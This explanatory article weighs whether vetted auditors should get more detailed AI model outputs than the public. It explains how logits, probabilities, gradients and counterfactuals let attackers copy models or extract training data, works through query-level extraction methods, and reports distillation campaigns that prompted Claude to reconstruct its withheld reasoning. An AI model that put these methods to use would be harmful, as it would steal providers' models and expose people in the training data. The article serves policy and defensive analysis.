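# Giving vetted auditors more detailed AI model outputs than the public receives

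## Why one model gives different users different amounts of detail

Companies that offer AI models as online services choose how much of each computation to send back to the customer. A model that sorts loan applications can return the word "approve", the word with a probability, or the numbers behind that probability. An output tier is the level of detail that a provider gives a class of user in the model's responses. Ordinary customers receive the public tier. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed adding an auditor tier, which would give more detailed outputs to approved regulators, auditors and safety researchers.

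Detailed outputs help outsiders check whether a model is accurate, fair or safe, but they also make it easier to copy the model or find out whose records the developer used to train it. The proposal to give vetted auditors more detail than the public responds to this conflict.

### From a bare label to raw reasoning

Suppose a bank sends loan applications to a model with three possible answers: approve, refer to a human, or decline. For each application the model computes one raw number per answer, called a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

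p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Here z_i is the logit for answer i and p_i is its probability. If the three logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The provider can show the bank any of the following.

| Level of output | What the bank receives |
|---|---|
| Label | approve |
| Rounded confidence score | approve, 0.7 |
| Top few probabilities | approve 0.659, refer 0.242 |
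| Full probabilities | approve 0.659, refer 0.242, decline 0.099 |
| Logits | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 |
| Explanation | income counted most; with a lower income the answer would have been "refer" |
| Raw reasoning | the full text a language model generates before its answer |

Anyone who has one of the first five outputs in the table can calculate all those above it, but those above it are not enough to calculate it. Even the full probabilities do not fully determine the logits, because adding 5 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged.

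A model can also output explanations, including feature weights, which measure how much each input counted, and gradients, which measure how much a slight change in an input would change the result. The example in the table ends with a counterfactual, a changed input that would have produced a different answer.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may process as "com", "put" and "ation". At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are converted into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks one token. Services that disclose the probabilities usually send their logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs", because the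 probability of a passage is the product of many token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A customer may get the logprob for the chosen token only, or for several other likely tokens as well.

Many recent language models also generate long reasoning text before they answer. The provider can return all of this text, a summary of it, or none of it.

Ten years ago, the public received fairly detailed model outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five machine-learning services and found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence scores along with the label, while PredictionIO did not. BigML reported its scores to five decimal places and Amazon to sixteen significant digits.

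### Copying a model and exposing its training data

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy, from its answers to queries. Using only the ordinary interface, the attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and trains a surrogate model on the pairs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) says the inputs may be public examples, synthetic data or the attacker's own legitimate queries. A more careful attacker picks each new query where the current surrogate is least certain. Tramèr and colleagues measured a copy's quality by how often it agrees with the original, both on realistic inputs and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model could accept. They also explained that a copy saves the per-query fee (Google then charged at least $0.50 per thousand predictions), can expose the training data, and lets a spammer or fraudster practise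 against a detector in private. Richer outputs reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, though labels alone can be enough.

Training a new model on an existing model's outputs, known as distillation, is also a routine engineering technique. Its use alone therefore does not distinguish a thief from a customer. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many AI providers prohibit distillation in their terms of service.

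Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's hospital file. If the training set held only patients of one clinic, finding that the record was in it reveals that the person was a patient there. The attack works because models tend to behave differently on examples from their training data. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 for a record it trained on and 0.80 for a similar one it did not. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested the attack on shopping records and on hospital stays in Texas. Later versions used other statistics, such as the prediction loss or the entropy (how evenly the probabilities spread over the possible answers). *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) argues that they all exploit the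 model's overconfidence on its training examples.

### Less for everyone, more for everyone, or a split

Auditors use a model's output probabilities to evaluate it. Bucknall and Trager point out that two standard measures of a language model, cross-entropy loss and perplexity, are calculated from these probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token of a real text, so an auditor who sees only generated words cannot compute it directly. A provider cannot send probabilities that work for calculating perplexity but not for training a surrogate model, so it can only choose who receives them.

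One option is to give every user less detail. *Securing AI Systems* treats this as the basic defence, with the model returning its classification but not its confidence score. This takes little effort and requires no vetting, but honest customers lose the scores too, and the protection is only partial. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted models from labels alone, though they needed many more queries. In the 2016 membership-inference tests, cutting the output to the single top class barely weakened the attack.

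At the other extreme, the developer publishes the model itself, and anyone can compute any output they like. Auditors then need no permission, and outside researchers have relied heavily on open models. Of the 18 papers by academics in Bucknall and Trager's sample of AI safety research, 10 studied only open-source models. But an open model is seldom the one an auditor most needs to examine. Several researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted to study behaviour that appeared only in the largest models, which were closed at the time. A developer who discovers a dangerous use after publication also cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safety features.

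The remaining option is to give approved auditors more detailed outputs than the public. This avoids the worst drawbacks of the other two options, but someone has to decide who counts as an auditor and keep the detailed outputs from spreading.

### How the idea of a split developed

Advice on cutting outputs came first. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute, published a catalogue for assessing AI applications in July 2021 and an English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2023. To prevent model extraction, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask operators to show that an application outputs only what its use requires. For example, users normally need only the most probable class, not the softmax vector, which lists the probability of every class. They recognise that limiting outputs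 may conflict with the duty to inform users and affected people, and they require operators to address and document any trade-off. They do not suggest a second channel for assessors here, although assessors are one of the catalogue's two intended audiences.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the general theory in *Structured Access* (2022). The term means a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to stop the user from putting the system to harmful use or escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet while keeping the model file on its own machines. Shevlane compares this with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

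Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish just enough information about software to allow good uses while preventing bad ones, because users either know too little to run it or know enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Determined users could find substitute code online, and everyone else was left unable to generate replies. If limiting what is published cannot separate good uses from bad, the developer has to separate users instead, so Shevlane suggests "tiered access for different types of actors". One version would give deeper access to approved researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Shevlane's shorter essay for a general audience, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, describes "special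 logins" that would show researchers more than commercial users see.

Shevlane argues against handing out information because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can easily pass it on. Both points apply to logits as much as to source code. A provider can cancel a researcher's login in a minute, but the outputs already saved on the researcher's computer stay there. The proposed promise of confidentiality is meant to address this, but it depends on the researcher keeping it.

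In October 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked how much access to AI models researchers need. They coded 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (further training), inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and background information such as the training data. Sampling includes logits and probabilities, which are the next level of access after plain text.

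Bucknall and Trager's counts show that access already depended on a researcher's employer. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 relied solely on models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of 18 academic papers. The sample overstates industry's share of the field, since Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for that to explain.

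They recommended what they called minimally sufficient access, meaning that researchers get only the access each project needs. They wanted providers to build a "research API", a programming interface separate in function from the commercial one, with visible logits, adjustable sampling and stable model versions. More sensitive forms of access would go only to researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements or proving that their own security was adequate. An independent board might review each application. The two authors conceded that it would be hard to decide who belongs in each tier and what counts as research.

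RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 people from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy to work on access for outside evaluators. Its summary of the event, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, found that the field still had no shared operational definition of access.

### What ordinary customers receive in late 2026

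Meanwhile, the public tier has come to offer less detail, including from OpenAI's language models. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities when reasoning was switched off, though requests for several runner-up tokens often ended in server errors. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, still accepted a reasoning setting of "none". According to the release entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither that setting nor log-probabilities.

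OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from their requests whenever reasoning is on. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models at the top of the range, cannot run with reasoning off, which rules out measuring them with log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, so the instruction leaves room for log-probabilities on those three. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the parameters in all cases, and to choose "low" reasoning where they previously chose "none".

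Google made a similar cut. In a post on Google's developer forum titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer using the name J_Kvt wrote that log-probabilities had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but that the newer models no longer returned them on either of Google's two interfaces. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a strategic decision. The reply was that the behaviour is "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It gave no reason and did not say whether the feature would come back.

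According to Anthropic's documentation, as late as October 2025 the company returned the full raw reasoning of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to any customer who switched the feature on. For the Claude 4 models it returned a summary, and it invited customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. The amount of reasoning a customer saw from a Claude 4 model could therefore depend on an arrangement with sales.

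Anthropic's current page, *Thinking*, describes stricter rules. No display setting returns the raw reasoning, and the passage on summaries no longer includes the invitation to contact sales, though private arrangements may still be possible. Customers can request a summary written by a separate model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field by default. Customers still receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back with the next message, and they pay for every token of it. On several models, trying to get the reasoning into the visible answer may trigger a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

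The three companies differ in how much they explain. Anthropic says it replaces raw reasoning with summaries for "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse. It gives speed as the main reason for leaving out the summary as well, because the answer starts to arrive sooner. OpenAI gives no reason in its guides, and an error message that developers quoted on its forum states only that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Google's forum confirms that the restriction is intentional but doesn't give a reason.

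The idea that providers are guarding against copying is therefore largely an inference, though a reasonable one for Anthropic, given the name of the refusal category. The evidence is weaker for log-probabilities. OpenAI withdrew them together with temperature and top_p, two settings that control how random the output is, so it may only have been simplifying the product. There may be a technical motive too. Once a model has worked out its answer in hidden reasoning, the probability of the final token depends on text the customer cannot see, and may be close to 1 however uncertain the answer was earlier. An auditor loses the same information whatever the motive, but the motive affects what the auditor can ask for. A company worried about copying might restore log-probabilities for people it trusts, whereas one that has stopped supporting the feature would first have to rebuild it.

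OpenAI already runs the kind of approval schemes an auditor tier would need. Its changelog lists a trusted-access programme for life-science research and another, called Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak has two levels of approval. Approved users get specialised models such as GPT-6 Rosalind and GPT-6 Cyber, but the entries don't list log-probabilities or raw reasoning among the benefits.

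## What each level of output gives away

A model small enough to write out in full shows exactly how much a user learns from each level of output.

### A credit model with eleven unknowns

Suppose a lender's model reads ten continuous features of an applicant, such as income, debt and years in the current job, and then approves or declines. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability of approval:

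z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + ... + w_10 x_10 + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the logit. (With only two possible answers, softmax reduces to this formula, and z is the difference between the two answers' logits.) The model consists of eleven numbers: the ten weights and the constant b.

Anyone who sees p exactly can calculate the logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.731, for example, gives a logit of 1.00. Because the attacker chose the applicant's features, each query gives one linear equation in eleven unknowns. Eleven queries are enough to solve for all of them, as long as no equation follows from the others. The simplest choice is one applicant with every feature at zero, whose logit is b, and ten applicants who each have a different feature set to 1. Each of those ten logits differs from b by one weight.

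Now suppose the lender rounds the probability to two decimals. An answer of 0.50 covers every true value from 0.495 to 0.505, so the logit may be off by up to 0.02 in either direction. Rounding hides more near 0 and 1, where an answer of 0.99 covers logits from 4.18 to 5.29. An attacker can reduce the error by asking about borderline applicants, and about more of them. Repeating one application doesn't help because the same rounded answer comes back. Different applications have rounding errors of different sizes and signs, which largely cancel when the attacker fits one set of weights to all the answers. As a rule of thumb, a hundred times as many queries leave about a tenth of the error.

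If the lender returns only "approve" or "decline", a single query no longer yields an equation, but the attacker can still find the boundary where the answer flips, z = 0, by repeated halving. The attacker takes one approved and one declined applicant, asks about the applicant halfway between them, and keeps the half whose two ends still have different answers. Twenty halvings shrink the gap by a factor of about a million. Ten boundary points determine the boundary in a space of ten features, just as two points determine a line in two dimensions, so the attacker can reproduce practically every decision the lender makes with about 200 queries.

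Labels do not reveal the scale of the scores. Doubling all eleven numbers leaves every decision unchanged but turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.88. A copy made from labels approves the same people as the original but doesn't show who passed easily and who barely passed. A fraudster could still practise on that copy, but a rival lender that sets interest rates by risk would need the scores.

A single explanation can reveal more than a single score. For any applicant, the gradient of this model's logit is the list of its ten weights, so one query reveals them all. To find b as well, the attacker needs an exact probability for the same applicant or one boundary point. If the lender publishes the gradient of the probability instead, each weight is multiplied by p(1 − p), and anyone who also has p can divide by that factor to recover the weights.

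Counterfactual explanations also reveal information that helps someone copy the model. Each one describes the nearest applicant who would have received the opposite answer. That applicant lies right at the decision boundary, so the explanation supplies a boundary point without a binary search. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyzes this method of copying theoretically.

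| What the lender returns | Queries needed | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 11 | All ten weights and the constant |
| Probability to two decimals | 11 for a rough copy, more for a close one | The same, approximately |
| Label | About 200 | The boundary, but not the scale of the scores |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | All ten weights |
| Gradient of the logit and exact probability | 1 | All ten weights and the constant |

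### Attacks on small models, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues solved the same kind of equations to copy logistic models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The number of queries depended on the number of features, not the size of the training set, so a model that cost a lot to train could still be copied with few queries.

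The same researchers then attacked models in their own accounts on two commercial services. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about seven cents. Copying a model that predicted income from 48,842 records took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Some of those queries were used to work out how Amazon converted the inputs before passing them to the model. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

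BigML let its customers charge others for decision trees, which sort an applicant through a series of questions and have no equation for an attacker to solve. Everyone who reaches the same endpoint of a tree receives the same confidence score. BigML reported scores to five decimal places, which often made a score unique to its endpoint. Researchers could therefore use the score to identify the path an applicant had taken, regardless of how well it measured creditworthiness. By changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to change, they copied a tree with 26 endpoints, built from German credit data, in 1,150 queries and about ten minutes.

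Rounding the logistic models' scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels. Rounding protected several of the trees better. With three or four decimals, more of their endpoints shared a score, and the attack on them largely failed.

Removing the scores altogether raised the cost much more:

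| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two answers | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic, several answers | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

These are averages. For the neural networks, the copies made from labels were also slightly worse, agreeing with the original on 99.2% of realistic inputs, compared with more than 99.9% for copies made from more detailed outputs. More labels might have closed the gap, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying the model would then be cheaper than paying for the service. Returning only labels can therefore protect a model whose value lies in the fees for using it, but a spammer trying to get past a filter may be willing to pay far more than those fees.

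An attacker can also use a stolen model to recover training data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack, which queried the model directly, needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or more than 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. The results looked the same as reconstructions from the original model. A provider that limits outputs only to protect its model may therefore also protect the people in its training data.

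Two years later, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) extended the gradient attack from linear models to a simple neural network with one layer of h hidden units, each of which is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model, so its gradient stays constant. When a unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. The attacker locates the switch by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different gradients, then subtracts one gradient from the other to get the unit's weights, apart from their sign. A final set of queries determines the signs.

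The proof covers networks whose hidden units have linearly independent weights. For such a network with h hidden units, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as h log h and does not depend on the number of input features, d. An attacker who sees only outputs needs about d times as many queries, because a gradient contains d numbers and an ordinary score contains one. For example, a network with 100 features and 20 hidden units has 2,020 parameters, so 21 gradients could in principle be enough, compared with about 2,000 scores.

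Milli and colleagues also tried a less exact method on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a surrogate to match the original model's gradients instead of its labels. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than matching labels, even without knowing the original's design. Heat maps that show which parts of an image affected a decision are often based on gradients, so a regulator who asks for them is asking for something close to the model itself, at least for models of this size.

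### What logits reveal about a language model

A large language model has billions of parameters and many nonlinear layers, so nobody can write down its equations and solve them, but its last step is linear.

Before choosing a token, the model condenses the preceding text into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The length h, called the hidden dimension, is the model's width and is usually greater in larger models. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives the logits.

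Suppose a toy model's hidden state has two numbers, s and t, and its vocabulary has three tokens with logits s, t and s + t. An observer who sees all three logits for many prompts will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the hidden state has only two numbers.

In a real model the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. If an observer collects its logits for 10,000 prompts, at most 4,096 of the lists can be linearly independent, and the rest are combinations of those. This is because the table of collected logits is the product of W, which has h columns, and a table of hidden states, which has h rows, so its rank cannot exceed h. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that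 the limit also holds for probabilities, after a standard conversion, so a provider does not remove it by sending log-probabilities instead of logits.

Computer arithmetic is inexact, so the redundant directions in the data are very small instead of exactly zero, and the observer looks for a sudden drop in size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found this drop at 2,047 on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The paper also showed that the same data reveal the last layer up to an unknown change of coordinates, meaning that the observer obtains W multiplied by some h-by-h table and cannot separate the two.

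Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, with which customers could make chosen tokens more or less likely. By raising different tokens into the top five, a customer could see the values of all of them in turn. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

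| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, published a figure. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The drop in their data came between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two, and corrupted answers can only push the count up, they estimated the true dimension at 4,096. That is reasonable, but it assumes that about 500 of the 6,000 answers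 were corrupted, which is a lot, and no published value exists to check it against.

The attacks reveal only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds 131 million of roughly seven billion parameters, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer and no immediate practical use for the last one. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. The hidden dimension does let a competitor guess the model's total size, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters. However, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger.

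An attacker who has collected enough full lists can also reconstruct new ones with far fewer queries. Every list is a combination of the same h basic lists, so about h values determine all the others. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension (h) of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cut the queries needed for each new list from at least 20,000 to 800. The attacker has to collect the initial set of full lists only once and can then share the result. Logits saved by one user could therefore reduce the queries someone else needs for a later attack, provided the public service still reveals a few values at a time.

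### How far restriction raised the price

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the 2024 disclosures. The experiments suggest that the logit bias setting mattered more than the log-probabilities. With log-probabilities for five tokens, Carlini and colleagues needed one query for every four logits. With logit bias but no log-probabilities, their best method still recovered logits precisely, using 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many. Removing logit bias blocked every method Finlayson and colleagues knew of for recovering full lists of token probabilities. A provider designing an output tier therefore has to consider which settings users control as well as which numbers the interface returns.

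*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., July 2026) showed that a stricter interface still leaks the hidden dimension. Its method, NightVision, uses no logit bias and only the log-probability of each token the model chose. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so repeating a prompt many times produces many different tokens, each with its own log-probability. After enough repetitions over thousands of prompts, some tokens have appeared under nearly every prompt. The log-probabilities of those tokens fill a complete table, and its rank indicates the hidden dimension as before.

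Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%, possibly because even the largest number of samples was too small for those models.

The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and typically about 400 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, estimating the model's width would cost $200,000 to $400,000. Two years earlier, finding the exact width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model cost between $200 and $800.

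Those sums involve different models and different prices. Ellis and colleagues compared token use on the same models and found that NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack, with a median of about 50. This may understate the increase, because they assumed the logit-bias attack would cover every token in the vocabulary, whereas Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that covering slightly more tokens than the hidden dimension is enough to find that dimension.

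Output limits do not affect the second part of NightVision, which measures how long the model takes to start answering prompts of different lengths. It combines these times with the estimated width to infer the number of layers and parameters. This takes only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the assumed price. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average, and the method has not yet been shown to work on the varied hardware of commercial services. Ellis and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Li that estimates a model's size from text alone, by testing how many obscure facts it can state correctly.

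The strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic return no log-probabilities, so NightVision's main method would not work on them. It might work if an auditor tier returned them. With full lists of logits, auditors could find a hidden dimension of 4,096 using around 5,000 short prompts, for less than a dollar at the same price. Any query budget (a cap on a user's questions) low enough to prevent this would be too low for useful work. A provider that gives auditors full logits should assume that they can learn the model's hidden dimension and much of its last layer.

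The provider could also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding columns to W and feeding them random noise, weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In their demonstration, a version of GPT-2 with a hidden dimension of 768 appeared to have one of 1,024. An auditor would need to know about the noise, because the logits would no longer be exactly the model's own.

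### Training text and the number of probabilities

Language models can also repeat passages from their training data word for word. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves that this risk is separate from membership inference, so a model can be safe from one and exposed to the other. A developer that tests only for membership inference may therefore miss passages that users can extract.

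One measure of risk is the expected number of queries needed to make the model produce a protected passage, which depends on how highly the model ranks each correct next token. Suppose a user can restrict the model to its k most likely tokens and make them equally likely. A correct token ranked fifth then has at best a one-in-five chance of being chosen. If the four tokens of a passage rank first, second, first and fourth, the chance of getting the whole passage is at most 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4, or one in eight, so the user should expect to need at least eight attempts.

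The calculation depends on how many probabilities the service returns. Liu and colleagues use the worst-case chance for tokens in the returned list and the model's ordinary probability for all others. Suppose the fifth-ranked token has an ordinary probability of 0.02. If the service returns twenty probabilities, the calculation uses the worst-case chance of 0.2 for this token, but if it returns three, the calculation uses 0.02. Such differences multiply over a passage of fifty tokens.

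The risk estimate therefore falls as the list gets shorter. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on passages from a collection of books. They counted a passage as extractable if the expected number of queries needed to extract it was no more than about 4.3 billion. Without defences, 20% of passages were extractable. Training the model to follow instructions and to avoid repeating its sources reduced the share to 0.4%, and adding limits on the interface reduced it to 0.03%.

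Training made the larger difference, a fiftyfold reduction compared with roughly thirteenfold from the interface limits. The thirteenfold figure needs some caution because a shorter list automatically lowers the estimate by applying the worst-case chance to fewer tokens. The study also assumes an attacker who already knows the passage and picks the ideal settings at every step, which no real attacker could do. Its results therefore give an upper bound on the danger and do not count passages that anyone took from a commercial service.

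Longer lists of token probabilities don't make a model's best-memorised passages easier to extract. If every correct token ranks first, a model that always picks its most likely token produces the passage in a single attempt, and the user needs no probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that repetitive material, such as form emails, and unusual passages with few similar ones in the data were especially easy to extract. Giving auditors long lists of probabilities would mainly add risk for passages that the model remembers less perfectly.

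### Copying from text alone

When Carlini and colleagues published their attack on the last layer, they left open whether it endangered developers more than distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. Anthropic published evidence on the scale of distillation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models.

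| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

Claude's interface returned no log-probabilities, as Liu and colleagues note in their comparison of services. Anything the three developers gained therefore came from text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

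DeepSeek's prompts also show how a user can ask for a substitute for an output that the provider withholds. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material similar to raw reasoning. In others, it had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that the grades could serve as a reward signal in training another model. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Competitors evidently want raw reasoning. It is less clear how much worse a reconstruction is than the original, and a provider that keeps the original for auditors protects only that difference.

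The statement is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company uses it to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The statement does not include a measurement of how much the copied answers improved the three developers' models. It is therefore better evidence that large-scale copying from text happens than that such copying works well.

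Withholding scores, logits and reasoning from the public can make it much harder to recover a model's parameters, width or exact probabilities, but it cannot hide abilities that paying customers see in every answer. To stop others from copying those abilities, a provider has to look for suspicious accounts. This is difficult when 16 million exchanges are spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

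Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. An auditor tier would create another such route, and each auditor account would be more useful than an ordinary one to someone trying to copy the model.

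## What auditors can do with more detailed outputs

An auditor tier is worth its risks only if the extra detail lets auditors learn things they could not learn from the public tier, or learn what the public tier would reveal with much less effort. The benefit depends heavily on what they are trying to find out.

### Testing a model for unequal treatment

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, ran the same fairness audits with labels, with confidence scores and with logits. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using two standard datasets. One was the 2018 California records from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US household survey, and the other was a widely used dataset called Adult. On each dataset, they compared a network with two hidden layers, trained for 30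 passes through the data, with a smaller one that had a single hidden layer of 16 units and was trained for one pass. An auditor then queried each network about people who were not in its training data, in random order, to check whether it treated men and women alike.

The study used two definitions of equal treatment. Statistical parity compares the share of all men and the share of all women who receive a positive prediction. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who actually earn more than $50,000, so the auditor has to know each person's true income group. Under either definition, a gap of up to 0.05 (five percentage points) counted as compliant.

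The auditor weighed the evidence after each query rather than fixing the number of queries in advance. With labels, the auditor found two pairs of rates for men and women: the pair that best explained the answers so far with a gap above 0.05, and the pair that best did so with a gap of 0.05 or less. The auditor declared a violation if the pair with the larger gap made the answers at least 16 times as probable as the other pair did, and declared the model compliant if the pair with the smaller gap made them at least 4.75 times as probable. Otherwise the auditor queried another person. An audit that reached 4,000 queries or ran out of people without a verdict was inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues repeated each audit 20 times with a different random order.

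For statistical parity, the mean number of queries was:

| Data and network | True gap | Labels | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, larger network | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, smaller network | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, larger network | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, smaller network | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

On the ACS data, logits cut the number of queries by about 70%, while scores barely helped. The Adult networks had gaps more than three times the tolerance, so a few hundred queries were enough even with labels. The ACS averages for labels understate how many queries a verdict takes, because 5 of the 20 audits of the larger network and 6 of the 20 for the smaller one were still undecided when they ended at 4,000 queries.

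All four networks in the table violated the tolerance, so the parity results show how quickly an auditor can catch an unfair model but not how quickly an auditor can clear a fair one. The equal-opportunity audits included two compliant networks, both trained on ACS data, with gaps of 0.020 and 0.009. Scores reduced the mean number of queries from 2,711 to 1,060 for the larger network and from 1,257 to 550 for the smaller. Audits with logits did worse and were often inconclusive, after an average of 3,329 and 2,829 queries respectively. The two Adult networks violated equal opportunity by a small margin, with gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, and most audits of them were inconclusive at every level of output.

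The three audits measured slightly different things. A rule about approval rates concerns decisions, but an auditor with scores compares men's and women's average scores. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, yet the lender approves all the men and none of the women. If every man scores 0.95 and every woman 0.60, the averages differ by 0.35, yet the lender approves everyone. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call the score and logit audits proxies for the decision rule.

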